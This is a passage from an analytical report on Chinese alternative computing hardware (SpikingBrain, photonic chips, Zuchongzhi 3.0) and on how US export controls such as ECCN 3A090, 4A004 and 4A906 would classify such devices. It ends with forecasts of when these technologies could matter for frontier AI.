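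A successor with 5 billion weights, described in *SpikingBrain2.0* (Pan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), relied on American chips. It used less than 7,000 hours of computing time on Nvidia A100s, which the United States stopped exporting to China in 2022. At 4 million tokens, the model began to answer ten times sooner than Qwen3-4B, the transformer it came from. But at 128,000 tokens it took 9.0 milliseconds to generate each token, compared with 6.3 for Qwen3-4B. It was also somewhat less accurate, averaging 66.3% on eight tests, compared with 69.6% for Qwen3-4B.

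The neuromorphic part of the paper is a simulation. The team designed a 28-nanometre circuit for spiking matrix multiplication and calculated that it would take up 71% less area and draw 46–48% less power than an 8-bit digital circuit at the same clock speed. The lower power saves energy only if both circuits finish the same work in the same time. Spikes occurred in 36% of the available steps, while Yan and colleagues calculated a limit of 5.7% for their own five-step example. The two designs encode numbers differently, but the high spike rate makes a large energy saving less likely.

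### Zuchongzhi's quantum sampling

*Establishing a New Benchmark in Quantum Computational Advantage* (Gao, Fan and colleagues, 2024) describes Zuchongzhi 3.0, a 105-qubit superconducting processor from the University of Science and Technology of China. The processor consists of two bonded sapphire chips with tantalum and aluminium parts. Its two-qubit operations have an average error of 0.38%, below the surface code's threshold of about 1%.

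The team used 83 of the qubits for random circuit sampling, in which a quantum computer repeatedly applies random operations and reads out its qubits. The task is useful mainly because it is hard to simulate on ordinary computers. Zuchongzhi took a few hundred seconds to produce a million samples. Gao and colleagues estimate that the American supercomputer Frontier would need 6.4 billion years to do the same, more than a million times as long as it would need for Google's 67-qubit experiment.

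Such estimates can fall quickly when classical algorithms improve. *Strong quantum computational advantage using a superconducting quantum processor* (2021) estimated that a supercomputer would need at least eight years to match an earlier Zuchongzhi processor. Gao and colleagues now estimate that generating a million samples from the same 56-qubit circuit classically would take 5.3 seconds, although the older estimate may cover more samples. Neither experiment ran an AI model.

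| Project | Hardware | Largest test described | Compared with | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taichi | Several photonic chips | Characters in 1,623 categories | Other photonic chips, existing AI chips | Laboratory device |
| LightGen | Photonic chip with over 2 million neurons | Images, video and 3D scenes | Nvidia's leading hardware | Laboratory device |
| Matrix solver | 40 nm resistive-memory chips | 16 × 16 matrices | One H100 core | Laboratory device |
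| Darwin Monkey | 960 neuromorphic chips | A brain-inspired language model | Other neuromorphic machines | Research machine |
| SpikingBrain | MetaX GPUs, later Nvidia A100s | Language model with 76 billion weights | Ordinary transformers | Working model on digital chips |
| Zuchongzhi 3.0 | 105 qubits on sapphire | Random sampling with 83 qubits | Google's Sycamore, Frontier | Laboratory device |

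### Laboratories, companies and state plans

In June 2026 Shanghai Jiao Tong University opened the Shanghai Key Laboratory of Integrated Photonic Computing Chips and Systems, which will work on optical components, chip designs, algorithms and commercial uses. *Facing US chip curbs, China launches photonics lab* (Jiang, 2026) reports that the lab's director, Zou Weiwen, called photonic computing an important path to greater computing power. He also said that researchers must still solve fundamental scientific problems before the chips can reach their theoretical performance.

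The university's partner is Lightelligence, the Shanghai-based company behind the PACE processor. *China opens photonic computing lab to bypass US chip curbs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Lightelligence listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in April and that its shares rose by about 380% on the first day. The company claims to be the first to deploy hybrid optical-electronic computing on a large scale. The share price rise is weak evidence about the chips. *Integrated photonic neuromorphic computing* lists PACE at 2.38 TOPS/W, slightly below the roughly 2.8 TOPS/W that Nvidia advertises for the H200 at 8 bits without skipped weights.

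China's CHIPX pilot line in Wuxi, which Tom's Hardware calls the country's first dedicated photonic chip fab, began mass-producing six-inch wafers in 2025. Each wafer has about a quarter of the area of the 300-millimetre wafers that leading chip fabs use. The Chinese company Prinano says it can make photonic chips by pressing patterns into a surface instead of printing them with light, but it hasn't disclosed its yield or volume. *China team cuts 3D optical chip production time from hours to seconds* (Kong, 2026) describes a laboratory method for making three-dimensional optical structures.

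China's five-year plan for 2021–2025 listed brain-inspired computing and a general-purpose quantum computer prototype among its research goals. In January 2024 the industry ministry and six other government bodies issued guidelines on "future industries" that called for breakthroughs in quantum and photonic computing. The five-year plan appeared more than a year before the October 2022 controls, so China would probably have funded some of this research anyway, but the controls gave it a stronger reason to continue.

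### How this compares with Ascend and SMIC

China's conventional chip industry is much larger and receives most of the money for chipmaking. SMIC, the country's largest contract chipmaker, reported capital spending of about $7.3 billion for 2024. That year the government also launched its third national chip fund with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). Both sums cover far more than AI chips.

*Securing the AGI Laurel*, Barath Harithas's analysis for the Washington think tank CSIS, projected that Huawei would produce 1.9 million Ascend AI chips over 2024 and 2025. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese companies delivered 1.65 million AI GPUs in 2025 alone. SMIC reached 7-nanometre production by 2022 without extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, by printing complex patterns in several simpler steps. Huawei was reportedly testing its own EUV machine, which would remove the EUV chokepoint.

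Government purchasing also favours conventional chips. China has blocked imports of Nvidia's H200 while certifying domestic accelerators for state buyers. Even in photonics, the largest business is links between conventional processors. Chinese companies ship nearly two-thirds of the world's optical transceivers, and one of them, Innolight, raised $6.8 billion in Hong Kong in 2026.

### Could China overtake with a different kind of chip?

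Harithas takes the possibility seriously. He expects China to invest in areas where export controls are weak or absent, such as neuromorphic computing. He also points out that China came to lead in electric cars without first mastering combustion engines. The comparison has limits, because electric cars already worked when Chinese companies began mass-producing them, while nobody has yet shown that an optical or analog chip can run a large language model competitively.

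Harithas also uses the history of X-ray lithography to show that forecasts about chipmaking are often wrong. In the 1980s, many engineers expected optical lithography to reach its limits soon, so IBM and Bell Labs invested heavily in X-ray lithography. But optical lithography kept improving and X-ray lithography lost out, much as IBM's superconducting computer lost out to silicon. The example therefore also shows the risk of investing in an alternative technology. CSIS acknowledges the risk that China could concentrate its money on the wrong technologies.

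The headlines about LightGen and the matrix solver give some grounds for dismissing the announcements as research publicity, but this criticism applies less to the research itself. Zuo and colleagues openly state that their solver is limited to 8-by-8 arrays and that larger arrays will require a new chip.

No developer, in China or elsewhere, has reported training a frontier model on alternative hardware. SpikingBrain, despite its name, was trained on digital GPUs with a small amount of computation. The 76-billion-weight model uses about 12 billion weights per token. At the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, its further training on 150 billion tokens took about 1.1 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations, or about 1/9,000 of the reporting threshold in Executive Order 14110.

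The claim that these devices bypass export controls is therefore only partly right. Chinese factories can make 40-nanometre resistive memory and 180-nanometre chips like ACCEL's without EUV, but so far neither technology can do the work of the GPUs that the controls restrict. A more practical use of older factories would be to make a digital chip like IBM's NorthPole, which SMIC could probably produce on its existing lines.

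## Do export controls cover alternative hardware?

American export controls clearly cover some alternative hardware, such as fast digital in-memory chips and large quantum computers. Analog, photonic and spiking chips are harder to classify, because the main rule for AI chips measures them as if they were digital processors. An older rule covers "neural" and "optical" computers of any speed, but its definitions fit few of today's designs.

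Both rules are in the Commerce Control List, which gives each kind of controlled item a code called an ECCN. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in the US Department of Commerce maintains the list. It appears in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. Some of the classifications below are interpretations of the list's wording, not official rulings.

### How ECCN 3A090 scores a chip

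ECCN 3A090 covers the chips most useful for AI. It gives each chip a score called total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak speed in trillions of multiply-accumulates (MACs) per second, and the 2 is there because each MAC is customarily counted as two operations. The bit length is that of the longer of the two numbers being multiplied. If a chip has several processing units, the exporter adds up their scores. If it can handle numbers of different lengths, the highest score counts. Extra speed from skipping zeros doesn't count. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits therefore scores 4,800, as does one that performs 600 trillion at 8 bits.

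The second measure is performance density, which is TPP divided by chip area in square millimetres. Only logic chips with non-planar transistors count towards the area. These transistors stand up from the silicon surface, and most manufacturers introduced them at about 16 or 14 nanometres.

| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
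| 3A090.b | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

A chip that scores less than 4,800 is exempt if its maker neither designed nor markets it for data centres. Paragraph 3A090.c covers HBM and similar DRAM that delivers more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. A foreign company that wanted to build photonic processors with HBM would therefore face the same memory controls as a GPU maker. The paragraph does not cover the stacked flash in IBM and Micron's analog chip, because flash is not DRAM.

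BIS changed the licence requirements for these chips in November 2026. *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), by the law firm Holland & Knight, lists the main changes, which do not include new TPP thresholds.

### What alternative chips would score

An analog array of 1,000 by 1,000 cells performs a million MACs per step. At a billion steps per second (1 GHz), it reaches 1,000 MacTOPS, so with 8-bit numbers its TPP is 2 × 1,000 × 8 = 16,000. This is about the same as an Nvidia H100, based on The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which equates 12 million TPP with about 750 H100s. At the same speed, a 64 by 64 array has a TPP of only 66. An array would need about 548 by 548 cells to reach 4,800.

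The next table applies the formula to devices from earlier sections, on the uncertain assumption that analog and optical operations count. Advertised speeds already count each MAC as two operations, so the table only multiplies them by the bit length.

| Device | Operations per second, in trillions | Bits | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 array at 1 GHz | 8.2 | 8 | 66 |
| Lightmatter's processor | 65.5 | 16 | 1,048 |
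| EnCharge's EN100 | More than 200 | 8 (assumed) | More than 1,600 |
| ACCEL, operations an equally accurate digital network needs | 301 | 8 (assumed) | 2,408 |
| ACCEL, operations in its optics | 4,550 | 8 (assumed) | 36,400 |
| Zhou and colleagues' photonic chip | 1,000–6,000 | 6 | 6,000–36,000 |
| 1,000 × 1,000 array at 1 GHz | 2,000 | 8 | 16,000 |

Lightmatter's processor scores below every threshold. The EN100 might reach the lowest one, but EnCharge sells it for laptops and workstations, so the exemption would probably apply.

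A chip's score can depend heavily on what counts as an operation. ACCEL, the Chinese image classifier, scores 15 times higher if every interaction of light with its etched glass plates counts, even though the plates can perform only one fixed calculation.

The score for Zhou and colleagues' chip is based on a speed that the system probably could not sustain. The rule uses a chip's theoretical peak speed, and it treats the highest speed the manufacturer advertises as that peak. A start-up that exaggerates its chip's speed to attract investors could therefore make the chip harder to export.

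### Bit lengths for voltages, pulses and samples

An analog signal has no bit length, so an exporter could use either the length of the digital number that enters the DAC or the precision that the hardware achieves. These can differ considerably, since precision usually falls as an optical chip runs faster. The choice could determine whether a smaller array exceeds 4,800, but it matters little for a very large one, since the 1,000 by 1,000 example exceeds 4,800 at anything above 2.4 bits.

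The Commerce Control List specifies how to count bits for analog-to-digital converters. Under ECCN 3A002, a converter's resolution is the number of bits in its digital output, and a note rules out using the "effective number of bits", which accounts for noise. BIS could reasonably count bits the same way for analog processors, but 3A090 contains no such note.

Spiking chips are harder to score because many of them add weights without multiplying. On a literal reading, such a chip has a TPP of zero because it performs no MACs. If each addition counted as a MAC between a 1-bit pulse and an 8-bit weight, the bit length would be 8, the longer of the two. The chip would then score as much per step as an ordinary 8-bit processor, although it needs several steps to represent one number.

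Chips that compute with random samples can produce an even larger discrepancy. A chip could combine a million of the AND gates described earlier, which multiply random streams of bits, with circuits that sum their outputs. At 1 GHz, it would perform 1,000 trillion 1-bit MACs per second, for a TPP of 2,000. But in the earlier example, each multiplication needed about 14,000 bits to bring the typical error below 1/256. If each finished product counts as one 8-bit MAC instead, the TPP falls to about 1.1.

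### Does the word "digital" exclude analog chips?

The thresholds in 3A090 apply to integrated circuits with "one or more digital processing units". The most important open question for alternative hardware is probably whether this wording covers chips that multiply with analog currents or light.

The entry's history favours a narrow reading. Its first version, from October 2022, had a separate line for "analog, multi-value, or multi-level" computing units. That line multiplied their speed in TOPS by 8 whatever their precision, which also avoided the bit-length problem. A year later, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), removed that line. An exporter could argue that BIS chose to stop covering analog units, but BIS was rewriting the whole formula and may not have meant to exempt them.

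Other parts of the current text support a broader reading. A note lists "neural processors" and "in-memory processors" among the chips that 3A090 includes, though both can be fully digital. The definition of TPP also sums the scores of all processing units on the chip, not only the digital ones. Almost every analog AI chip has some digital circuits, so one could argue that these circuits bring the chip within the entry and that its analog operations then count towards the total.

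A purely optical or analog chip without digital arithmetic is probably outside 3A090, while a mixed chip may or may not be covered. A cautious company would ask BIS for an official classification before exporting a fast chip.

A note to ECCN 4A090, the entry for computers, names analog and hybrid computers, but they need a licence only if they contain a chip that meets the limits in 3A090. The entry therefore covers an analog computer with an H100 inside, but not one whose chips all fall outside 3A090.

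### Chips from older factories

The definition of chip area creates another gap because it counts only area with non-planar transistors. Suppose a company makes a data-centre chip with a 500 by 500 analog array that runs at 1 GHz with 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 4,000. If the chip measures 200 square millimetres and has non-planar transistors, its performance density is 20 and 3A090.a covers it, provided that analog operations count. If the company makes the same design on a 28-nanometre line with planar transistors, none of the area counts, and calculating performance density would mean dividing by zero.

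The most natural reading is that the density tests don't apply to chips made on older production lines, which leaves only the total processing performance threshold of 4,800. This exemption makes sense for digital chips, which are usually inefficient when made on older lines. But analog arrays made on those lines can perform well, so the exemption could help them much more.

Hybrid photonic chips may have the opposite problem. Lightmatter's optical parts take up a lot of space, but only the area of the 12-nanometre control chips would count, because the optical parts are not logic chips with non-planar transistors. A faster version could therefore have a very high performance density despite its large size.

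Other entries cover some of the parts in a photonic computer. ECCN 3A001 includes fast electro-optic modulators for analog signals if they lose little light and need only a low voltage. ECCN 3A002 covers converter boards and modules with 8 or 9 bits of resolution that take more than 1.3 billion samples per second. These controls probably matter most to a foreign company that buys parts to build its own processor, because a finished computer normally has its own classification.

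### ECCN 4A004 and its three old definitions

ECCN 4A004 covers "systolic array computers", "neural computers" and "optical computers", along with components specially designed for them. The entry sets no minimum speed. Exporters need a licence to send these items to China, but not to most American allies.

The entry is much older than today's AI chips. It has been on the list of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls, since the list took effect in 1996. Similar wording appears to go back to the early 1990s, under the group's Cold War predecessor, COCOM. At that time Bell Labs had just demonstrated its optical processor and Intel was selling its ETANN chip.

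The definition of systolic arrays shows most clearly how old the definitions are. Engineers use the term for the grid of arithmetic units in Google's TPU, but in 4A004 it means a computer whose user can control the flow and modification of data at the level of individual logic gates. TPU users can't do that, so the TPU falls outside the definition.

The entry defines an optical computer as one that uses light to represent data and whose "computational logic elements" are based on "directly coupled optical ...". The Bell Labs processor fits well, because one light beam controlled the switch for another. A hybrid photonic chip like Lightmatter's meets the first condition but may not meet the second, because electronics take over after each multiplication. The optical elements within each multiplication arguably do pass light directly to one another, but engineers don't usually count multiplication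 as logic, so the hybrid chip is probably outside the entry. A chip that also performs nonlinear functions with light, like the one from Penn Engineering, comes closer to the definition.

The definition of a neural computer covers hardware that mimics neurons and can change "the weights and numbers of the interconnections" based on earlier data. An inference chip with fixed weights cannot learn in this way, however quickly it runs a neural network. NorthPole and IBM's analog inference chips are therefore probably outside the definition, because other computers calculate their weights and load them. Intel's Loihi 2 is more likely to be covered because it can adjust its own connections while running.

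Living neurons meet the second half of this definition better than any chip, since they strengthen, weaken, grow and lose connections. It is unclear whether they "mimic" neurons, because the entry was presumably written without living neurons in mind.

As a result, a small research chip that learns may need a licence for export to China, while a far more powerful chip with fixed weights may not. 4A004 has no speed threshold, so if it does cover a device, the problems with calculating TPP don't arise.

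### Newer rules that depend on TPP

Recent rules use TPP for new purposes, so uncertainty about a chip's TPP now has wider effects. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips bound for China and Macau. Among other limits, these chips must have a TPP under 21,000 and total DRAM bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second, according to Covington & Burling's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026).

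The second limit makes sense for GPUs because they need fast DRAM to generate text. An in-memory chip with no DRAM would meet it automatically, however quickly it could use its weights. The 1,000 by 1,000 array, with a TPP of 16,000, would also meet the first limit. BIS could still refuse the licence, but it would have to consider the application on its merits.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026 and extends the controls to cloud computing. Exporters need a licence to send controlled chips to any data centre that they know will provide computing above a total limit of 12 million TPP to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule covers items under 3A090,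 except HBM, and 4A090 and related entries. Alternative chips outside those entries would not need a licence under this rule, so a cloud company could offer Chinese customers any amount of computing on them.

According to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), exports of advanced GPUs to about 40 countries already required licences, and BIS used the same rule to add Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

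One rule depends more on how a factory made the chip. Fabs and packaging companies must presume that 3A090.a covers any logic chip made at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, or with non-planar transistors. A designer that BIS trusts can overcome the presumption by certifying the chip's scores. In some cases, the fab or an approved packaging company can also overcome it by certifying that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors. From 2027, the limit is higher for packages without HBM. The November rule reduced these options for designers in certain countries.

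This presumption could apply to alternative chips because of their electronics. Lightmatter's package has 50 billion transistors, and its control chips use a 12-nanometre process. The manufacturer would therefore need a trusted designer to certify that the processor's TPP is only about 1,048. The presumption would not apply to a chip made entirely on a 40-nanometre line with flat transistors.

BIS can also act without rewriting the list. In August 2022 it sent Nvidia a letter requiring licences to sell the A100 and H100 to China, more than a month before it published the general rule. A similar letter could quickly stop a known American company from exporting a powerful analog chip, but BIS would first have to recognise the chip's importance.

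### Quantum computers and very cold electronics

BIS added export control entries for quantum computing in September 2024. ECCN 4A906 uses a sliding scale, so a machine with more qubits can have a higher error rate and still need a licence. The error rate is the average for an operation on two neighbouring physical qubits.

| Physical qubits | Covered if the error rate is no higher than |
|---|---|
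| 34–99 | 0.01% |
| 100–199 | 0.1% |
| 200–349 | 0.2% |
| 350–499 | 0.3% |
| 500–699 | 0.4% |
| 700–1,099 | 0.5% |
| 1,100–1,999 | 0.6% |
| 2,000 or more | Any error rate |

A computer with the specifications of China's Zuchongzhi 3.0 would not be covered. It has 105 qubits, but its error rate of 0.38% is almost four times the limit for that number of qubits. The limit loosens abruptly at 100 qubits, as Quantinuum's Helios shows. The company reported 98 physical qubits and an error rate of about 0.08% when it launched Helios in 2025. That error rate is eight times the limit for 34 to 99 qubits, but Helios would be covered if it had two more qubits of the same quality.

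The scale works better for machines that could threaten cryptography. In the earlier comparison, even the smallest published design for breaking RSA-2048 needs 22,593 physical qubits, so 4A906 would cover it at any error rate. The entry also covers qubit chips and control equipment specially designed for controlled machines.

The export control on quantum computers excludes quantum annealers, which tackle optimisation problems by letting qubits settle towards a good solution. The company D-Wave sells annealers with thousands of qubits. Excluding them is reasonable from a cryptographic standpoint, because they can't run Shor's algorithm.

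Two other entries control equipment that has to work at very low temperatures:

- ECCN 3A901 covers CMOS chips designed to operate at 4.5 kelvin or below, and certain very quiet amplifiers for reading qubits.
- ECCN 3A904 covers coolers that can remove at least 600 microwatts of heat at 0.1 kelvin or below for more than 48 hours. It also covers two-stage pulse tube coolers that can stay below 4 kelvin and remove at least 1.5 watts at 4.2 kelvin or below.

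These entries could also affect superconducting AI computers, which operate at about 4 kelvin. A small test system might use a controlled pulse tube cooler, and any CMOS circuits beside the superconducting logic could fall under 3A901. But a large computer would probably use an industrial helium plant of a different type, which 3A904 does not list. 3A901 doesn't cover the superconducting logic itself, because Josephson junctions are not CMOS. The logic is digital, though, so 3A090 should apply to a superconducting chip that scores at least 4,800.

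### Allied controls, the Entity List and investment rules

The quantum entries require licences for exports to every country, with an exception for countries that have introduced equivalent controls. Spain, France, the United Kingdom, Canada, the Netherlands and Japan had adopted controls on quantum computers by late 2024, several with the same minimum of 34 qubits. The European Union added quantum computers to its common list in 2025. These governments acted in parallel because new Wassenaar controls need the consent of every member, including Russia.

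Allied action matters more for quantum computing than for GPUs. Bluefors, which makes refrigerators for quantum computers, is Finnish, and several leading quantum-computer companies are European or Canadian. American controls alone would leave a buyer with many other suppliers.

Controls on particular customers do not require regulators to define a technology. When BIS puts an organisation on its Entity List, suppliers generally need a licence to send it anything subject to American export rules, even an item with no ECCN. In May 2024 BIS listed 22 Chinese organisations for their quantum work, including the University of Science and Technology of China, which built Zuchongzhi. A listing could also stop a known military laboratory from buying an analog chip that fits no ECCN, but it would not stop a buyer that BIS has not identified.

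The Treasury Department controls investment separately. Since January 2025, its rules have prohibited Americans from making certain investments in Chinese companies that develop quantum computers with any number of qubits or produce critical parts such as dilution refrigerators. The rules also prohibit the same investments in Chinese companies that design chips above the 3A090.a thresholds or chips for use at 4.5 kelvin or below. Americans who invest in most other Chinese chip designers must notify the Treasury.

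The government would therefore learn about many investments in Chinese photonic or analog start-ups even if their chips had no clear TPP. The rules make a large exception for publicly traded shares, so they would generally not prevent an American from buying Lightelligence shares on the Hong Kong exchange. Congress gave the investment programme a statutory basis in December 2025.

### Should governments control new hardware early?

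Supporters of early controls argue that restrictions work best while few companies can make a technology and before rivals have bought enough of it to copy it. Early controls are also cheaper, because exporters have little revenue to lose. The argument is strongest for quantum computers, because even one machine that could forge the signatures on AI chips would do damage that later controls could not undo.

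Critics reply that early controls can slow the research a country hopes to lead. Many quantum laboratories rely on foreign scientists, and American law treats sharing controlled technology with a foreign national as an export to that person's country. BIS reduced this burden by allowing many such transfers if organisations report them, but small companies and universities still have to keep records.

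Governments may also choose the wrong thresholds when nobody knows which machines will be useful. An ordinary computer can store the full state of 34 qubits in about 275 gigabytes of memory, as much as a large server holds, so the smallest machines covered by 4A906 pose little danger by themselves. Controls can encourage foreign competitors too, and Chinese laboratories have already built their own dilution refrigerators.

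For analog and photonic chips, clearer wording would be a more useful first step than broader controls. BIS could restore the 2022 line that multiplied analog speed by 8 and specify how to count operations that use light, pulses or random samples. Most research devices would remain well below the thresholds. Lightelligence's PACE, for example, has a 64 by 64 array and would score only 66 if it ran at 1 GHz.

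## When could an alternative matter for frontier AI?

Several kinds of alternative hardware are already sold for specialized tasks. They are unlikely to run a large share of the most capable AI models before the mid-2030s, and there is too little evidence to say when anyone could train such a model on them. These estimates are rough because they rest on a few historical cases and on a type of forecast that has often been wrong.

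### Three steps

A new technology can matter at three levels. The first is a niche product, which customers regularly buy for a limited task, such as recognising sounds in a battery-powered sensor. The second is a noticeable share of inference, taken here as 10% of spending on the hardware that runs AI models. The third is frontier training, where a developer uses the technology for much of the arithmetic needed to train one of the most capable models.

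To turn a laboratory chip into a niche product, a manufacturer has to make it repeatedly with an acceptable yield, the share of chips that work. This gets harder as chips grow. If a photonic chip needs all of its million components and each works with a probability of 99.9999%, 37% of the chips will be usable. Spare components and calibration can reduce these losses. *An in-depth look at Google's first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU)* (Sato and Young, 2017) gives a rule of thumb that a chip's cost rises with the cube of its area, so doubling the area makes the chip about eight times as expensive.

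To take a noticeable share of inference, an alternative needs enough memory for large models, software that runs customers' programs with little rewriting, and production in large volumes. The research firm Omdia expects companies to ship more than 20 million data-centre accelerators a year by 2028, according to Laser Focus World's *Photon Bridge Raises €10M to Tackle AI's Emerging Laser Bottleneck* (2026). An alternative that made up a tenth of those shipments would need to ship more than 2 million units a year.

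Training hardware must also survive about a million changes to every weight and stay accurate for months across thousands of connected chips. Only a few companies train frontier models, and a failed run could set them back by months, so they have good reason to avoid unproven hardware.

### How long earlier technologies took

Google considered building a chip for neural networks as early as 2006. Sato and Young write that the need became urgent in 2013, when Google realised that growing demand could force it to double its number of data centres. The 15-month TPU project described earlier began in 2014, according to Google's slides *In-Data Center Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit*. The team saved time by putting the chip on a card that fitted into a disk slot in existing servers, and the first chips worked without corrections. Those chips could only run inference, but by 2018,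 about four years after the project began, Google was training BERT on later TPUs.

The table compares the TPU with three technologies that required new manufacturing methods. Their dates are approximate.

| Technology | Starting point | Use in volume | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's TPU | Project start, 2014 | Google's data centres, 2015 | 1.25 |
| HBM | AMD begins development, 2008 | AMD graphics cards, 2015 | 7 |
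| Silicon photonics for data links | Intel's first gigahertz modulator, 2004 | Intel's data-centre transceivers, 2016 | 12 |
| EUV | First printed patterns, mid-1980s | Mass-produced chips, 2018–2019 | About 33 |

Photonic and analog in-memory chips most resemble HBM and silicon photonics, because factories can make them with existing equipment and some new steps. The first large photonic processors appeared in Nature in 2025, so adding 7 to 12 years suggests volume production between 2032 and 2037. IBM described its large analog chips in 2023, so the same interval suggests 2030 to 2035 for those. Hardware that needs new factories or materials could take as long as EUV did.

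Four cases are a very small sample, and because all of them succeeded, they provide no information about the chance of failure. IBM's superconducting computer and the Cray-3, by contrast, never reached volume production. The development times also depend on when the count starts. The TPU took nine years if counted from 2006, and silicon photonics took about 30 if counted from the first research in the 1980s. All four technologies were also additions to conventional digital computers, so their developers could keep using those computers' software and memory.

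### What forecasters and companies expect

The International Roadmap for Devices and Systems is a long-term forecast for chip technology written by engineers from industry and universities. Its chapter on alternatives, IEEE's *Beyond CMOS* (2023), concludes that nobody has identified a device that can compete with the CMOS transistor and that CMOS will remain the main basis for chips "for the coming years". It adds that an accelerator based on another technology would probably have to perform about ten times better than a CMOS version to be worthwhile. Google had a similar goal for the TPU, aiming to make inference ten times cheaper than on GPUs.

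The roadmap's verdict is based partly on a benchmark of simple arithmetic circuits, in which most of the new devices were slower than CMOS, used more energy, or both. Devices based on electron spin came closer to matching CMOS on tasks that resembled a neural network. Many of these results come from simulations. They also concern transistor replacements, so they are weaker evidence about chips that use light only for multiplication.

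The Geneva Science and Diplomacy Anticipator (GESDA), a Swiss foundation, is much more optimistic. GESDA's *Unconventional Computing* expects photonic hardware to become mainstream in AI within five years. It expects neuromorphic computing to dominate in robots within ten years and to become the basis of AI within 25. It expects computing with living neurons to still be limited in ten years by the difficulty of packaging the cells and keeping them alive. Researchers in these fields chair the committee behind the forecasts. One of them, Johannes Schemmel, heads a Heidelberg laboratory that develops neuromorphic chips. They know the technology well, but their laboratories could benefit from optimistic forecasts.

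Market analysts disagree. Gartner's *The Future of Computing* (2025) forecasts that 70% of large organisations will use "hybrid" supercomputing platforms by 2029, up from less than 10% in 2025. These platforms combine conventional chips with quantum, photonic and neuromorphic ones. The forecast is hard to interpret because an organisation might count as a user even if GPUs did nearly all of its work. In *Is a paradigm change needed to realize AGI?*, Peddie expects neither photonic nor neuromorphic chips to displace Nvidia before 2028, and considers software the main obstacle. Gartner sells advice on new technology and Peddie's firm sells market reports about it, so both profit from interest in the subject.

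Companies with products to sell give the earliest dates. In November 2026 the German company Q.ANT showed a language model running on an AMD GPU and a photonic processor. The photonic processor performed a Fourier transform, which separates a signal into its frequencies, in place of one demanding part of the model's attention calculation. Q.ANT plans to sell such systems in the second half of 2027 (Peddie, *Q.ANT brings Fourier transforms into light*, 2026). The Russian article *ИИ-модель запустили на оптическом процессоре* (2026) notes that the announcement did not compare speed or energy use.

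Another start-up, Neurophos, plans to ship its T100 photonic processor in 2028, with a target of 300 to 350 TOPS/W. The processor's planned 768 gigabytes of HBM could hold a trillion weights at 4 bits each. If the T100 works as planned, it would be a serious competitor in inference, but it would still depend on the memory makers that governments can already control.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

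Researchers have long sought a replacement for the silicon transistor without producing one. According to Das, in *ITRS Assessment and Benchmarking of Emerging Logic Devices*, the earlier international roadmap began to emphasise new devices in its 2003 edition. In 2014 experts voted on 14 kinds of new logic device and ranked carbon nanotube transistors, tunnelling transistors and nanowire transistors among the most promising. The nanosheet transistor, a close relative of the nanowire transistor, has since entered mass production. This supports the experts' judgement, but the nanosheet transistor improved CMOS rather than replacing it.

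Companies have often set dates for new hardware that proved too early. In 2010 HP and Hynix (now SK hynix) announced plans for memory made from resistive cells, which HP expected to sell by about 2013. The product never appeared. In the late 1990s Intel and its partners hoped to have extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography in production by the mid-2000s, but it arrived more than a decade late. EUV also shows that a technology can succeed after a long delay.

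Predictions about the limits of silicon have been too early as well. In *Roadmap Says CMOS Ends ~2024*, Merritt (2017) reported that roadmap engineers expected traditional scaling to end by about 2024. Progress has become harder and more expensive, but TSMC began mass production of a denser, 2-nanometre generation in late 2025. The engineers were right that stacked chips and new designs would provide more of the improvement. These examples are not a systematic sample, but both kinds of error led people to expect competitive alternatives too soon.

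### How many years from 0.1% to 10%?

Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion, including networking equipment, for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, 110% more than a year earlier. That is a rate of about $430 billion a year. Digital Engineering 24/7 reports an estimate by Peddie's firm that neuromorphic chip sales totalled between $87 million and $340 million in 2025, or 0.02% to 0.08% of Nvidia's current rate. The firm expects sales of $3.3–4.1 billion by 2031–2034, still less than 1% of that rate. Much of the demand comes from small connected devices.

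Suppose a technology has 0.1% of the market and its share doubles every year. After n years, it reaches 10% when:

0.1% × 2<sup>n</sup> = 10%

n = log<sub>2</sub>(100) = 6.6

An alternative that starts with a 0.1% market share and doubles it every year would have 6.4% after six years and 12.8% after seven. To reach 10% at Nvidia's current scale, its annual sales would have to grow from about $430 million to $43 billion.

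Doubling revenue is not enough if the market is growing too:

| Yearly growth of the whole market | Years from 0.1% to 10% if the challenger's revenue doubles yearly |
|---|---|
| 0% | 6.6 |
| 30% | 10.7 |
| 50% | 16.0 |
| 100% or more | Never |

A challenger that doubled its revenue over the past year would still have grown more slowly than Nvidia. The market can't keep growing at that rate for long, but even 30% annual growth adds about four years to the calculation.

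Established companies can grow much faster than start-ups. Nvidia's newest platform, Vera Rubin, brought in nearly $20 billion in its first quarter of production shipments, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. Nvidia already had the customers and the software, and it had ordered parts far in advance. If Nvidia or a large cloud company adopted an alternative technology, the technology's share could rise within two or three years of a working product. A start-up would find this much harder, partly because Nvidia's supply commitments have reached $390 billion. Multiyear memory contracts account for most of the latest increase, and they could leave less memory for challengers that need it.

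### Could AI shorten hardware development?

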